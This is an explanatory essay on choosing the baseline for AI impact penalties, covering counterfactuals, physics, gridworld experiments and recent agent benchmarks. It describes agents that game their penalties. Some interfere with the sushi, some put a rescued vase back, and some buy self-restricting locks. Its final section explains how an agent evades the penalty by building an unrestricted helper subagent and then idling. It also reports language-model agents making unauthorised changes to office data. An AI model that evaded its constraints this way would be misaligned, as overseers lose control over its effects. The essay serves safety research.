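# Can Physics Fix the Baseline for Measuring an AI System's Impact?

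## What a baseline is and which choices it contains

An impact measure is a method for discouraging an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. It comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. People who write rewards tend to specify the task but leave out most of the damage the agent could do along the way, which researchers call side effects. Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so researchers have looked for one general penalty on change. To measure change, the penalty needs a reference point, called the baseline. The baseline is a state of the world, or a probability distribution over states, with which the penalty compares the actual state.

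Suppose a vase is travelling along a conveyor belt. If nobody lifts it off, it reaches the end, falls and breaks, and an agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small simulated world around this case. At every time step t their agent receives the total reward

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

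where s_t is the state of the world, a_t the agent's action and r the reward for the task. The state that follows the action is s_{t+1}, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state for the same moment. The function d, the deviation measure, gives the distance between the two, and the number β sets how much that distance costs. With a sensible β the penalty stops some changes and lets others through. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and the task reward should outweigh the penalty for that. An agent that only has to cross a room can walk round a vase at the cost of a little time.

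The baseline and the deviation measure are separate choices, and each can introduce its own faults. If d measures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred, whichever baseline the designer picked. Other faults come from the baseline itself. For example, suppose d is 1 when the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. The agent lifts the vase off at step 2. If the agent had left it alone, the vase would have broken at step 5. At step 6 the agent is standing still beside the intact vase.

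| Baseline | What it compares the actual world with | The vase in that world | Penalty at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent was deployed | Whole, on the belt | 0 |
| Initial inaction | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since deployment | Broken | 0.5 |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing instead of its last action | Whole, off the belt | 0 |

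Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent keeps losing half a point per step for having done its job, which gives it a reason to put the vase back (offsetting). The starting-state baseline seems harmless here, but if other people also change things, it gives the agent a reason to stop them (interference). Researchers still use these baselines. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the no-action scenario as the usual reference point in this field, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise version, on the grounds that it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction.

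These definitions contain a direction of time that is easy to miss. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) writes the initial inaction baseline as T(s_t | s_0, π) and the stepwise one as T(s_t | s_{t−1}, π). Here π is a policy of never acting, and T is the distribution over later states that results from following π from an earlier state. The designer chooses the earlier state and the policy, but the forward direction is built into T.

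### Forward and backtracking counterfactuals

"Had the agent stood still, the vase would have broken" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold. It is a forward counterfactual, because it concerns what would differ after the supposed change, whereas a backtracking counterfactual concerns what would have differed before it. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, illustrates the two with Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Both lines of reasoning sound right when followed separately. Lewis argues that counterfactuals are vague, that context settles the vagueness, and that we ordinarily settle it by leaving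 the past as it was.

Causal models make the contrast exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the kind that matters here, a set of variables with one equation for each variable that depends on others. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its direct effect turns the equations into a causal graph. For the belt, let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose the agent lifts whatever its camera sees:

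- Seen = Vase × (1 − Fault)
- Lifted = Seen
- Broken = Vase × (1 − Lifted)

Vase (whether there is a vase on the belt) and Fault (whether the camera has failed) get their values from outside the model. In the actual run, Vase is 1 and Fault is 0, so the agent sees the vase and lifts it, and nothing breaks.

One way to work out what would have happened if the agent had not lifted the vase is to intervene, which means replacing the equation for Lifted with Lifted = 0 and leaving the other equations alone. In the graph, this means "breaking the arrows" that point into Lifted, so the change can affect only the variables downstream of it. The vase is still on the belt, the camera still sees it, and Broken comes out as 1. Backtracking instead keeps all three equations and looks for different outside values that would have produced Lifted = 0. The two simplest changes are that there was no vase,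 so nothing broke, or that the camera had failed, so the vase still broke, and the equations alone don't determine which one to use.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through the same divergence with numbers. Their model has X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z, where the U terms are background conditions. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which forces the background values to be 1, 1 and −1. Had Y been 3, what would Z have been? Intervening on Y leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 3. Backtracking gives 3 if the whole difference lies in U_Y, 4 if it lies in X, and 3.5 if the two share it equally, with infinitely many other solutions. To get a single answer one has to add a rule for which background conditions count as closest to the real ones.

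This would be a bad property for an impact penalty. If the world without the lifting is a world without a vase, then the lifting saved nothing, and the agent's reasons for acting have changed what counts as the effect of its action. However, von Kügelgen and colleagues treat the two kinds of counterfactual as suited to different tasks, and backtracking is the natural kind for diagnosis, where the aim is to find what must have gone wrong earlier.

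### What the laws of physics leave open

So a baseline should run forward in time. At first sight, the laws of nature give no reason to prefer that direction.

Physicists describe the vase at two levels. Its microstate is its exact physical state. In classical mechanics, this is the position and momentum of every particle, which takes 6N numbers for N particles. Its macrostate is a coarse description, such as "whole, at room temperature", that an enormous number of microstates share. Coarse-graining means grouping microstates into macrostates.

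The laws that take one microstate to the next work equally well in both directions. Roughly, as *What Is 'The Problem of the Direction of Time'?* puts the classical case, if the laws allow a sequence of states, they also allow that sequence with its order and all its velocities reversed. A film of the breaking vase, played backwards, shows shards leaping off the floor and closing into a vase, and no equation of motion forbids this. The symmetry has a known exception in the weak interactions between subatomic particles, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*, this exception does not seem to be responsible for the one-way behaviour of heat.

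The two films differ in entropy. Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, gives Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century definition as S_B(X) = k_B log μ(Γ(X)), where X is the microstate, Γ(X) the macrostate it belongs to, μ the volume of that macrostate in the space of all microstates, and k_B a constant. Entropy is high when a great many microstates belong to the same macrostate. The same material has vastly more possible microstates as a heap of shards on a slightly warmed floor than as a vase, so a system that moves from microstate to microstate will almost certainly pass into larger and larger macrostates.

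That argument also works backwards. If most of the microstates compatible with the present description lead to higher entropy later, then most of them also came from higher entropy earlier. This implies that the ice cubes in a cup of coffee used to be smaller and have grown. To avoid this absurd conclusion, physicists and philosophers add the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a special state, usually taken to be one of very low entropy. Chen defends it as a candidate for a fundamental law, while others regard it as a boundary condition, a fact about how the universe happened to start.

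Suppose we change the exact state of the room as the agent's gripper closes on the vase, so that the gripper is a metre away instead. If we run the laws of physics forward from this altered state, the vase breaks. If we run them backward, the past also differs from what actually happened. Chen makes the same point with a finger and a nuclear button, arguing that given the equations of motion alone, a change to the present makes large differences to both the past and the future. An inaction baseline nevertheless keeps the whole actual past and lets only the future vary, though nothing in the equations identifies the past as the part to keep.

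One can stipulate that the past is held fixed. Lewis described a recipe that does this by joining the altered present smoothly to the actual past and letting events develop from there under the actual laws. Inaction baselines use the same procedure. Lewis granted that the recipe fits a wide range of counterfactuals and explains their asymmetry, but it does so by fiat, and he was not satisfied with it. It applies only to suppositions about a particular time, so it cannot handle "if kangaroos had no tails", and it rules out exceptions such as time travel, however odd the circumstances. *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics* raises the suspicion that there may be nothing further to explain. Perhaps holding the past fixed is a convention that is part of what counterfactuals mean, and we could have adopted the opposite one and held the future fixed.

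The rule that causes come before their effects seems to matter too much to be only a convention. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, imagine holding a ticket for a lottery that was drawn yesterday but whose result has not been announced. It would be absurd to do something now in order to have won, and a convention about how to use the word "cause" does not explain why. They see two serious alternatives. One is that a physical asymmetry lines causes up with earlier times. Lewis looked for it in the size of the violations of natural law that an altered history would need, and David Albert looked for it in the universe's low-entropy beginning. The other is that the asymmetry comes from the standpoint of creatures who deliberate.

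T already runs forward, and no one has proposed to penalise an agent for altering the past, so a designer could fairly set aside the question of time's direction. But T does not settle the next decision, which is how the agent comes to be inactive in the comparison world. Physical accounts of counterfactuals offer specific help with that decision.

Few works connect research on side effects with research on the direction of counterfactuals. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of side-effects research, Naiff and Goel (2023) take the long history of writing on counterfactuals as a hint that baselines are harder to define than they look, then turn to the standard options. A short essay from a research training programme, *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, does connect the two. It mentions low-impact AI as a use for a good theory of counterfactuals, and it describes one well-defined physical kind,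 in which one chunk of atoms is replaced by another and the laws of physics are run from there. But it objects that if we paste a rain cloud into a clear sky to find out how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain, the picnickers will be alarmed by a cloud that came from nowhere. The belt example has the same problem. If the agent is replaced with air as it reaches out, anyone in the room sees a machine vanish, so part of the measured impact comes from the vanishing. No known work derives a baseline from a physical explanation of why counterfactuals run forward, so any link between that explanation and a baseline has to be inferred.

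### The choices

The starting-state baseline compares the world with a state that really occurred, and the designer only has to choose which moment to use and how finely to describe it. An inaction baseline requires more choices, and a default will settle any that the designer overlooks.

1. Direction. The comparison keeps the past and varies the future, or the other way round.
2. How the alternative comes about. The designer can set the agent's action from outside, as an intervention does, or follow Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who wrote an early proposal for low-impact AI, and condition on the event that the system never gets switched on. A third way is to alter the physical state and run the laws.
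3. What counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a noop, a special action with the same effect as the agent being off for one step. For a robot beside a belt that is clear enough. For an agent at the wheel of a car on a motorway, as Lindner and colleagues point out, doing nothing probably means a crash.
4. When the branch begins. The alternative history can leave the actual one at deployment, or just before the last action. It can also leave at the present moment, in which case, Naiff and Goel observe, the comparison is between two possible futures and no longer involves a counterfactual about the past.
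5. How finely to describe the world. At the level of atoms every action has an enormous impact. At the level of "vase whole" or "vase broken", most actions have none.
6. Which chance events to keep. If a random jolt sped up the belt in the actual world, the comparison world can contain the same jolt or a fresh draw. In the numerical model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, keeping the background conditions makes Z exactly 3 when Y is set to 3. Drawing them afresh makes Z 3 only on average, with a variance of 2.

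These choices interact. "Never deployed" and "deployed but idle" can be different baselines because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the mere presence of a machine can influence what happens around it. The level of description also affects how much the chance events matter. Naiff and Goel give the example of a lifted finger that disturbs the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. If the description is fine enough to register such things, almost any two histories end up far apart, and the penalty no longer distinguishes a careful agent from a careless one.

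### When a choice is not arbitrary

Whether a baseline is arbitrary depends on what would count as a good reason for each choice, and three standards are worth keeping apart.

The most demanding claim is that physical facts fix the choice, so that someone who knew all the physics and nothing about the designer's wishes would make the same choice. Direction is the best candidate. If the low-entropy beginning of the universe makes the future depend on the present in a way that the past does not, then the forward baseline has a physical basis. The level of description is a much weaker candidate. Chen notes that the boundaries between macrostates are vague until someone stipulates the size of the cells, and that entropy is therefore vague too. He expects some ways of drawing the cells to support scientific generalisations better than others, so physics may narrow the options without reducing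 them to one.

A choice can also escape the charge if every reasonable option gives the same result. Physicists rely on this in one version of the statistical assumption that accompanies the Past Hypothesis. That version assumes only that the first microstate was typical of its macrostate. It doesn't specify which of several probability measures to use, because the same microstates are typical under all of them. On the belt, any description coarse enough to ignore single atoms and fine enough to distinguish a vase from shards will give the same answer about whether the vase broke. But each option excluded as unreasonable needs its own defence, and in a chaotic environment the remaining options may still give different results.

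The remaining standard is purpose, which justifies a choice if it does the job the measure exists to do. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for pricing the risk of what AI agents do, is an unusually explicit example. An action counts as having side effects if it changes certain listed items, such as ledgers, databases or legal commitments, compared with what a no-op would have done, and if the agent cannot undo the change freely and at once. The contract names both the items and the no-op. It also bars the operator from choosing the no-op after seeing the price, since the operator would otherwise pick whichever default made the agent's effects look smallest. None of this involves physics, and for an insurer it hardly needs to. Fixing the no-op in advance protects against manipulation but not against error. If the parties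 agree on a dangerous no-op, every later comparison will treat the danger as normal.

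## Testing the three standard baselines in small simulated worlds

The vase on the belt is one of several small simulated worlds that researchers built to see how an agent behaves under each baseline. The results are easier to compare if we write the baselines in symbols. As before, s_t is the actual state at time t, and s_0 is the state at deployment. Let s_t^(k) be the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had acted exactly as it did until time k and then taken the noop at every step. The branch point k is the time at which this alternative history splits from the actual one.

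- The starting-state baseline is s_0, which has no branch point.
- The initial inaction baseline is s_t^(0). The alternative history branches off at deployment and grows by one noop with every step.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is s_t^(t−1). The alternative history branches off just before the last action and contains a single noop. The branch point moves forward with the agent, so both histories share everything the agent did earlier.

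An inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be at the same moment if the agent had not acted. The starting-state baseline measures change since deployment, so it includes changes the agent did not cause.

### The Sushi and Vase worlds

In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested the starting-state and initial inaction baselines in gridworlds, simulated rooms in which an agent moves from square to square. Their 2019 revision added the stepwise baseline, which Lindner and colleagues credit to Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli.

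Two of the worlds contain a conveyor belt that advances one square after every action. In the Sushi world, the belt carries a dish towards a person who eats it on arrival, and the agent's task is unrelated to the food. The Vase world is the belt example from before, with a reward of 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Its episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving. In the 2018 version, the two worlds had the same rules except for the 50-point reward, but the designer wants the agent to leave the dish alone and save the vase.

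The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimates with experience. In the 2019 experiments, each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, taking fewer and fewer random actions over the first 9,000 and none in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues repeated each test with 20 random seeds. A score hidden from the agent was 1 for the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 for the fault the world was designed to expose.

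They crossed the three baselines with three deviation measures, all of which look at what the agent can still bring about. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In a world without chance this is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With γ set to 1 (the undiscounted version), R records only whether the trip is possible. With s′_t as the baseline state, the measures are:

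- Unreachability, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), which is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state.
- Relative reachability, the average over all states s of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0). This adds up the states that are harder to reach from the actual world than from the baseline.
- Attainable utility, which replaces the states with a list of other reward functions and measures how much the agent's best achievable result on each has changed.

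| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Scores 0 with relative reachability and attainable utility; passes with unreachability | Passes |
| Initial inaction | Passes | Scores 0 with discounted unreachability and relative reachability; passes with undiscounted measures that count only losses |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes |

The stepwise baseline looks best on this evidence, and for a while its users treated it as the best. But the entries that break the pattern show that the branch point is only one of the causes.

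### Interference

The agent took the person's sushi off the belt under the starting-state baseline. Once the person eats the sushi, states that contain it are unreachable, and the agent is penalized for that loss as if it had eaten the sushi itself. The agent avoids this penalty by removing the sushi, which keeps those states reachable.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this fault. An interference incentive exists if, when the task reward is removed and only the side-effects term remains, some policy does better from the initial state than the baseline policy of doing nothing. The paper's smallest example has two states. By default the world passes from x_0 to x_1 and can never return, but the agent can hold it at x_0. An agent rewarded for keeping both states reachable will hold the world at x_0 indefinitely, even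 when no task requires it.

In a deterministic world, an inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. An agent that takes only noops produces exactly the history it is compared with, so s_t equals s_t^(k) and the deviation is zero, the minimum possible, at every step. This is true for every k, so the incentive is removed wherever the branch point is. The Sushi failure comes from using a baseline with no alternative history.

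The 2020 experiments support this. An agent with an auxiliary reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable took the sushi once per episode on average. When Krakovna and colleagues stopped rewarding it for tasks that would have become impossible anyway if it had done nothing from the start, the average fell to 0. With a neural network estimating the auxiliary reward, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05.

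Unreachability passed the Sushi test only because the agent cannot restore the starting state in this world whatever it does, as Victoria Krakovna explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The agent cannot return both itself and the dish to where they started, so the penalty is constant and does not affect its behavior. In a world where the starting state stayed within reach, the same measure would give the agent a reason to interfere.

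### Offsetting

In the Vase world, the agent under the initial inaction baseline took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put the vase back. The calculation that explains this uses the numbers from the earlier belt example. The deviation is 1 while the vase is whole in one history and broken in the other, β is 0.5, the agent lifts the vase at step 2, and an untouched vase breaks at step 5. If the agent puts the vase back in its original place at step 3, the vase breaks at step 6.

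| What the agent does | Steps with a deviation | Total penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the vase | None | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts it and leaves it safe | 5 to 20 | 8 | 42 |
| Lifts it and puts it back | 5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

Changing β does not help. Leaving the vase safe is worth 50 − 16β and putting it back is worth 50 − β, so putting it back is better for any β between 0 and 50. Once β reaches 50, the agent does best by not touching the vase. Krakovna and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2018 with a penalty on differences in the positions of objects. The agent returned the vase below a threshold and ignored it above that.

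The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, so the branch point matters in this example. At step 3, the vase is already off the belt in the alternative history, so standing still incurs no penalty then or later.

The deviation measure matters too. With undiscounted relative reachability and the same baseline of inaction since deployment, the agent leaves the vase alone. The vase is broken in the baseline world and whole in the actual one, but the agent could still break it, so every state reachable from the baseline is also reachable from the actual world and the penalty is zero. With discounting, the measure adds a penalty of 1 − γ because the broken state is a step away instead of already present. In a simplified version of the world, Krakovna and colleagues show that with T steps left the agent will break the vase if Tβ(1 − γ) exceeds the reward lost by moving it. In the gridworld, moving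 it loses no reward, so any positive penalty is enough to make the agent break it.

The undiscounted measure gets its good result because it doesn't penalize anything the agent could reverse, including taking the sushi, which the agent could always put back. In the 2018 tests, an agent with this measure sometimes knocked the dish off the belt by accident while exploring, and then had no reason to return it. Because the two worlds shared their rules, a measure that doesn't penalize saving the vase won't penalize taking the food either.

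A third world, Box, isolates the deviation measure. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Nothing else in the room moves, so s_0 and s_t^(0) are the same state and choosing between them has no effect. With undiscounted relative reachability, the agent kept the box out of the corner for values of β from 0.05 to 2, which earned 43 points on the hidden score. With the penalty on positions, it never did, because the penalty was the same for a push into the corner as for a push to the side. At low values of β, that agent took the route that left the box in the corner, which earned 35.

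The remaining cause of the Vase failure is the reward. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had come to think it was badly designed, because the agent earned points for rescuing the vase and lost nothing if the vase broke afterwards. In the first version of the world, the agent had already learned to collect repeated rewards by putting the vase on and off the belt. The fix was to arrange the belt so that the agent can never catch up with a vase it has put back. Krakovna called this hacky and said she had become less excited about the test.

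### When the agent should undo its own actions

An agent should sometimes undo its own actions. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door on its way out.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. Suppose the penalty also covers later consequences, predicted by assuming the agent does nothing more. The agent is then penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and by the same amount whether or not it later closes the door. One step later, the door is open in both the actual world and the baseline, and the vase breaks by default. Leaving without closing the door adds no penalty, while closing it would count as a new deviation. The initial inaction baseline instead compares the actual world with one in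 which the agent stayed at home, the door stayed shut and the vase stayed whole. Closing the door makes the actual world more like that one, which reduces the penalty. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended branching at the start of the episode, reversing the preference of their 2019 revision.

Lindner and colleagues conclude from the two cases that undoing an effect is good when the effect was only a means to the task, like the open door, and bad when it is a consequence of completing the task, like the unbroken vase. The initial inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both kinds of effect, and the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither.

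This limits what the choice of branch point can achieve. In both cases the agent changes something, and the change persists unless the agent reverses it. The physical events alone don't show which change was the purpose and which was a by-product. A rule that sets k without reference to the task will therefore get one of the two cases wrong, regardless of the physics of time's direction. This is an inference from the examples, but the Sushi and Vase worlds support it, since the same events require opposite behaviour when only the reward differs.

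### Rewarding a task that stays done

If the penalty can't distinguish purposes from by-products, perhaps the reward can. The proposal is to branch the baseline at deployment, allow all offsetting, and reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. The task reward then specifies what the agent should do, leaving the penalty to cover what it should avoid.

Suppose the agent in the belt example gets 1 point for every step on which the vase is whole and off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50. An agent that lifts the vase at step 2 and leaves it safe earns 19 points and loses 8 to the penalty, for a total of 11. If it puts the vase back at step 3, it earns 1 point and loses 0.5. Leaving the vase safe is now the best policy as long as β is below about 1.19. The door example still gives the right result, because the agent gets no reward for an open door.

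Lindner and colleagues make three objections:

1. States in which the task is done can have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it pursue those states and accept the damage.
2. Many tasks have no finished state. A robot that sorts parcels all day earns its reward bit by bit, and the designer cannot point to a condition that should then persist.
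3. An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. With a single payment it would have nothing left to lose.

The objection about shutdown applies only if the designer stops scoring the agent when it shuts down. The other two are harder to answer, and they lead to a more general difficulty that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised with Krakovna. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, the benefits include people's longer lives and everything they go on to do. A designer cannot list all those consequences in a reward, but a penalty based on distance from the world without the cure will apply to them. Krakovna replied that she was not sure how to separate such effects from side effects, and that doing so might require information about human preferences.

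Krakovna also mentioned a compromise: resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task. In the notation above, k stays at 0 until the agent finishes and then jumps to that moment. The open door counts against the agent on its way to the store, and the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent has rescued it. This handles both examples correctly. But the reward signal now determines the branch point, so the method needs a clear moment of completion, and any mistake in the reward carries over to the baseline. She called this hacky too, and Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needs a new baseline that permits the wanted kind of offsetting and prevents the unwanted kind.

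### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled on a replacement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the stepwise form and compares the estimated value of each action with the value of doing nothing in the same state. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a similar penalty to language-model agents, measuring each action against a default such as deferring or doing nothing.

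*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* branches at deployment and uses a world without the agent as its baseline. It models the agent's absence with a separate set of transition probabilities for the environment, rather than as another action the agent could take. The definition is meant for theoretical analysis, not as a training penalty. It compares the value of whole histories under the designer's true preferences, and an agent's performance is detrimental if its expected value is lower than that of the history without the agent. By this standard, saving a vase is a gain, and nothing encourages the agent to put it back. The same branch point failed in the Vase world, but offsetting disappears here because the comparison distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones, which an impact penalty is supposed to work without knowing.

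Tests of language-model agents can avoid the counterfactual. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. The evaluation program collects every change the agent made and replays them in order on the starting state to check whether the agent reached its goal. It counts any change that is not on the list as collateral damage, apart from a few bookkeeping entries. If an agent should cancel one meeting in a series but also cancels the whole series, it has reached its goal and caused damage. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.2% of the 2,211 runs caused such damage, as did 12.8% of the runs that reached their goal.

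The starting state causes no problems as a baseline here, for the same reason as in the Box world. Only the agent changes the simulated office, so the starting state is also the one that inaction would have produced, and there is nobody to interfere with. In a live mailbox, where colleagues write at the same time, comparing states would bring back the Sushi problem. Checking the agent's own changes against a list would avoid this, since other people's changes aren't counted. However, this method handles cases like the open door badly. If an agent cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it, neither change is on the list, so the repair counts as further damage.

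The list of permissions takes the place of a baseline, and people have to draw it up. Three annotators who had not written the benchmark reviewed a sample of the disputed changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, agreeing with the program on 72 of them, and had no majority on some others. When *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts only the changes that people outside the organisation could see, the damage rate halves to 7.6%.

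## Comparing futures after each action: delayed effects, inconsistency and helper agents

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high window. One step later the vase is in the air and still whole, as it would be if the agent had done nothing, so the plain stepwise baseline shows no damage. When the vase hits the pavement, the comparison world branches off from a moment when the vase was already falling, so the vase breaks there too. The agent never receives a penalty for breaking it. The stepwise agents that passed the Sushi and Vase tests used a repair for this fault, but the repair has its own problems.

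### Inaction rollouts

An inaction rollout predicts what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. After every action, the repaired method runs two rollouts, one from the actual state s_t and one from the stepwise baseline state s′_t. The dropped vase breaks in the first rollout and stays on the windowsill in the second.

To reduce each rollout to a number, Krakovna and colleagues give every state a value V, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state from it. They then average V along the rollout, with weights that shrink over time. If I(s) is the state that follows s after one noop, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the rollout value is

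RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + …]

In a world without chance, this gives a recursive formula:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

The version printed in the paper multiplies the last term by 1 − γ a second time, which does not match the sum. The penalty compares RV(s′_t) with RV(s_t).

For example, let V be 1 while a vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. The agent puts the vase on a belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. The rollout value is 0 for the broken vase, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 one step earlier, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 when the vase has just landed on the belt. If the agent had left the vase alone, the value would be 1. The agent therefore immediately receives a penalty of 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 for putting the vase on the belt. If it then stands still, both rollouts contain a vase on a belt, so it receives no further penalty.

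In this example, damage that arrives n steps later produces a difference of γⁿ. The difference is 0.81 after two steps, 0.12 after twenty and about 0.005 after fifty, so an agent that can choose when the damage happens has a reason to delay it. A γ closer to 1 weakens this incentive. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used a simpler version that compares the two rollouts at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses any effect after that step. Both versions need a model of what the world does while the agent is idle, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one in their experiments.

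### The red light

With rollouts, the agent in the earlier door example had no reason to close a door it had opened. The same fault is more serious in a car. Suppose an agent must drive along a straight road from A to B. Once it accelerates, the car keeps its speed, so doing nothing means driving on. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light between A and B. For simplicity, let the deviation be 1 if the pedestrian gets hurt in one rollout but not in the other, and ignore discounting. As before, β is the penalty for one unit of deviation.

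1. The agent accelerates. If it did nothing more, the car would hit the pedestrian. In the baseline the car is still parked and the pedestrian is safe. The agent pays β.
2. Suppose the agent now does nothing. The car hits the pedestrian, but the baseline is also a world in which the agent did nothing at this step, so it contains the same collision. The agent pays 0.
3. Suppose it brakes instead. The pedestrian is safe in the actual world and hurt in the baseline. A measure that counts every difference costs the agent another β, and a measure that counts only losses costs it nothing.
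4. After braking, the agent waits for a green light and drives on. Nobody is in the way, so it pays 0.

| What the agent does | Penalty under stepwise inaction with rollouts | Penalty under initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drives through the red light | β | β at every step after the collision |
| Brakes, waits and drives on | β or 2β | 0 |

Braking also delays the reward for reaching B, so under the stepwise baseline it is not the best choice at any value of β. The car stays parked if β is high and runs the red light if β is low.

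The initial inaction baseline handles this case correctly. In its comparison world, the car always stays parked and the pedestrian unhurt, so braking keeps the actual world close to it. The agent stops as long as the penalties after a collision would outweigh what it loses by waiting. The same incentive to match the baseline made an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt.

A designer could keep the stepwise baseline but penalize the agent only for predicted damage that later happens. A driver who braked would then receive no penalty for the collision. But the penalty for accelerating would depend on the agent's next action, and the stepwise baseline is appealing partly because computing it takes only the previous state and the last action. The initial inaction baseline also requires extra information, namely the number of steps since deployment.

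### Binding a later self

Another objection to the stepwise baseline is that it can make an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that what the agent wants at one time conflicts with what it will want later. Such an agent will give something up to restrict its own later choices.

Suppose the deviation measure is attainable utility with a single reward function, which gives a reward of 1 the first time a robot stands on a red button, discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step. The robot starts seven steps from the button, and pressing it is not part of the robot's plan. The direct route to its real goal brings it within three steps of the button, then leaves it seven steps away at the end.

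As the robot walks, its ability to collect the red-button reward rises from 0.8⁷, about 0.21, to 0.8³, about 0.51, and then falls back. The robot is penalized for both the rise and the fall, about 0.60β in total. Suppose it can first permanently disable the one movement that would take it onto the button, a movement it would never have made. Its ability drops from 0.21 to 0, so it is penalized 0.21β once and then walks the same route with no further penalty. Someone could therefore sell the robot this lock for almost 0.4β of its reward and give it nothing useful in return.

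Moving the branch point back to deployment doesn't solve this. Nothing else in the robot's world moves, so the initial inaction baseline compares it with a robot that stands seven steps from the button forever. The robot would then want a subtler lock that keeps the button exactly seven steps away wherever the robot walks, because it would incur no penalty. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, attributes the problem to the deviation measure. If a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting what it can do. A measure that depends only on the state of the world creates no such incentive, because the penalty then works like an ordinary reward, and an agent that maximises a fixed reward gains nothing by restricting itself.

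### Building a helper

An agent can also leave its own restrictions in place and build a helper, called a subagent, that does not have them. *Appendix* (2020), one of a series of posts by Armstrong, sets the problem in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end, where a robot earns its reward. Alcoves along the wall contain devices that give a robot the permanent power to teleport. The penalty depends on the robot's ability to press a red button that it can reach only by teleporting, so any step towards or away from an alcove incurs a penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from an alcove, and never gains the power.

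The penalty works so far, but if parts are within reach, the robot can build a second robot without changing its own distance from the alcoves. It switches the second robot on and then takes only noops. The second robot goes straight to an alcove, learns to teleport and jumps to the blue button. According to *Appendix*, this is worth doing if walking to the button would take three turns longer than building the helper.

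The first robot incurs no penalty because an idle agent always matches its stepwise baseline, whatever the helper does. The same property removed the incentive to interfere with the sushi. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in the series, points out that this property prevents any deviation measure from penalizing the idle agent in a deterministic world, since the distance between identical states is zero.

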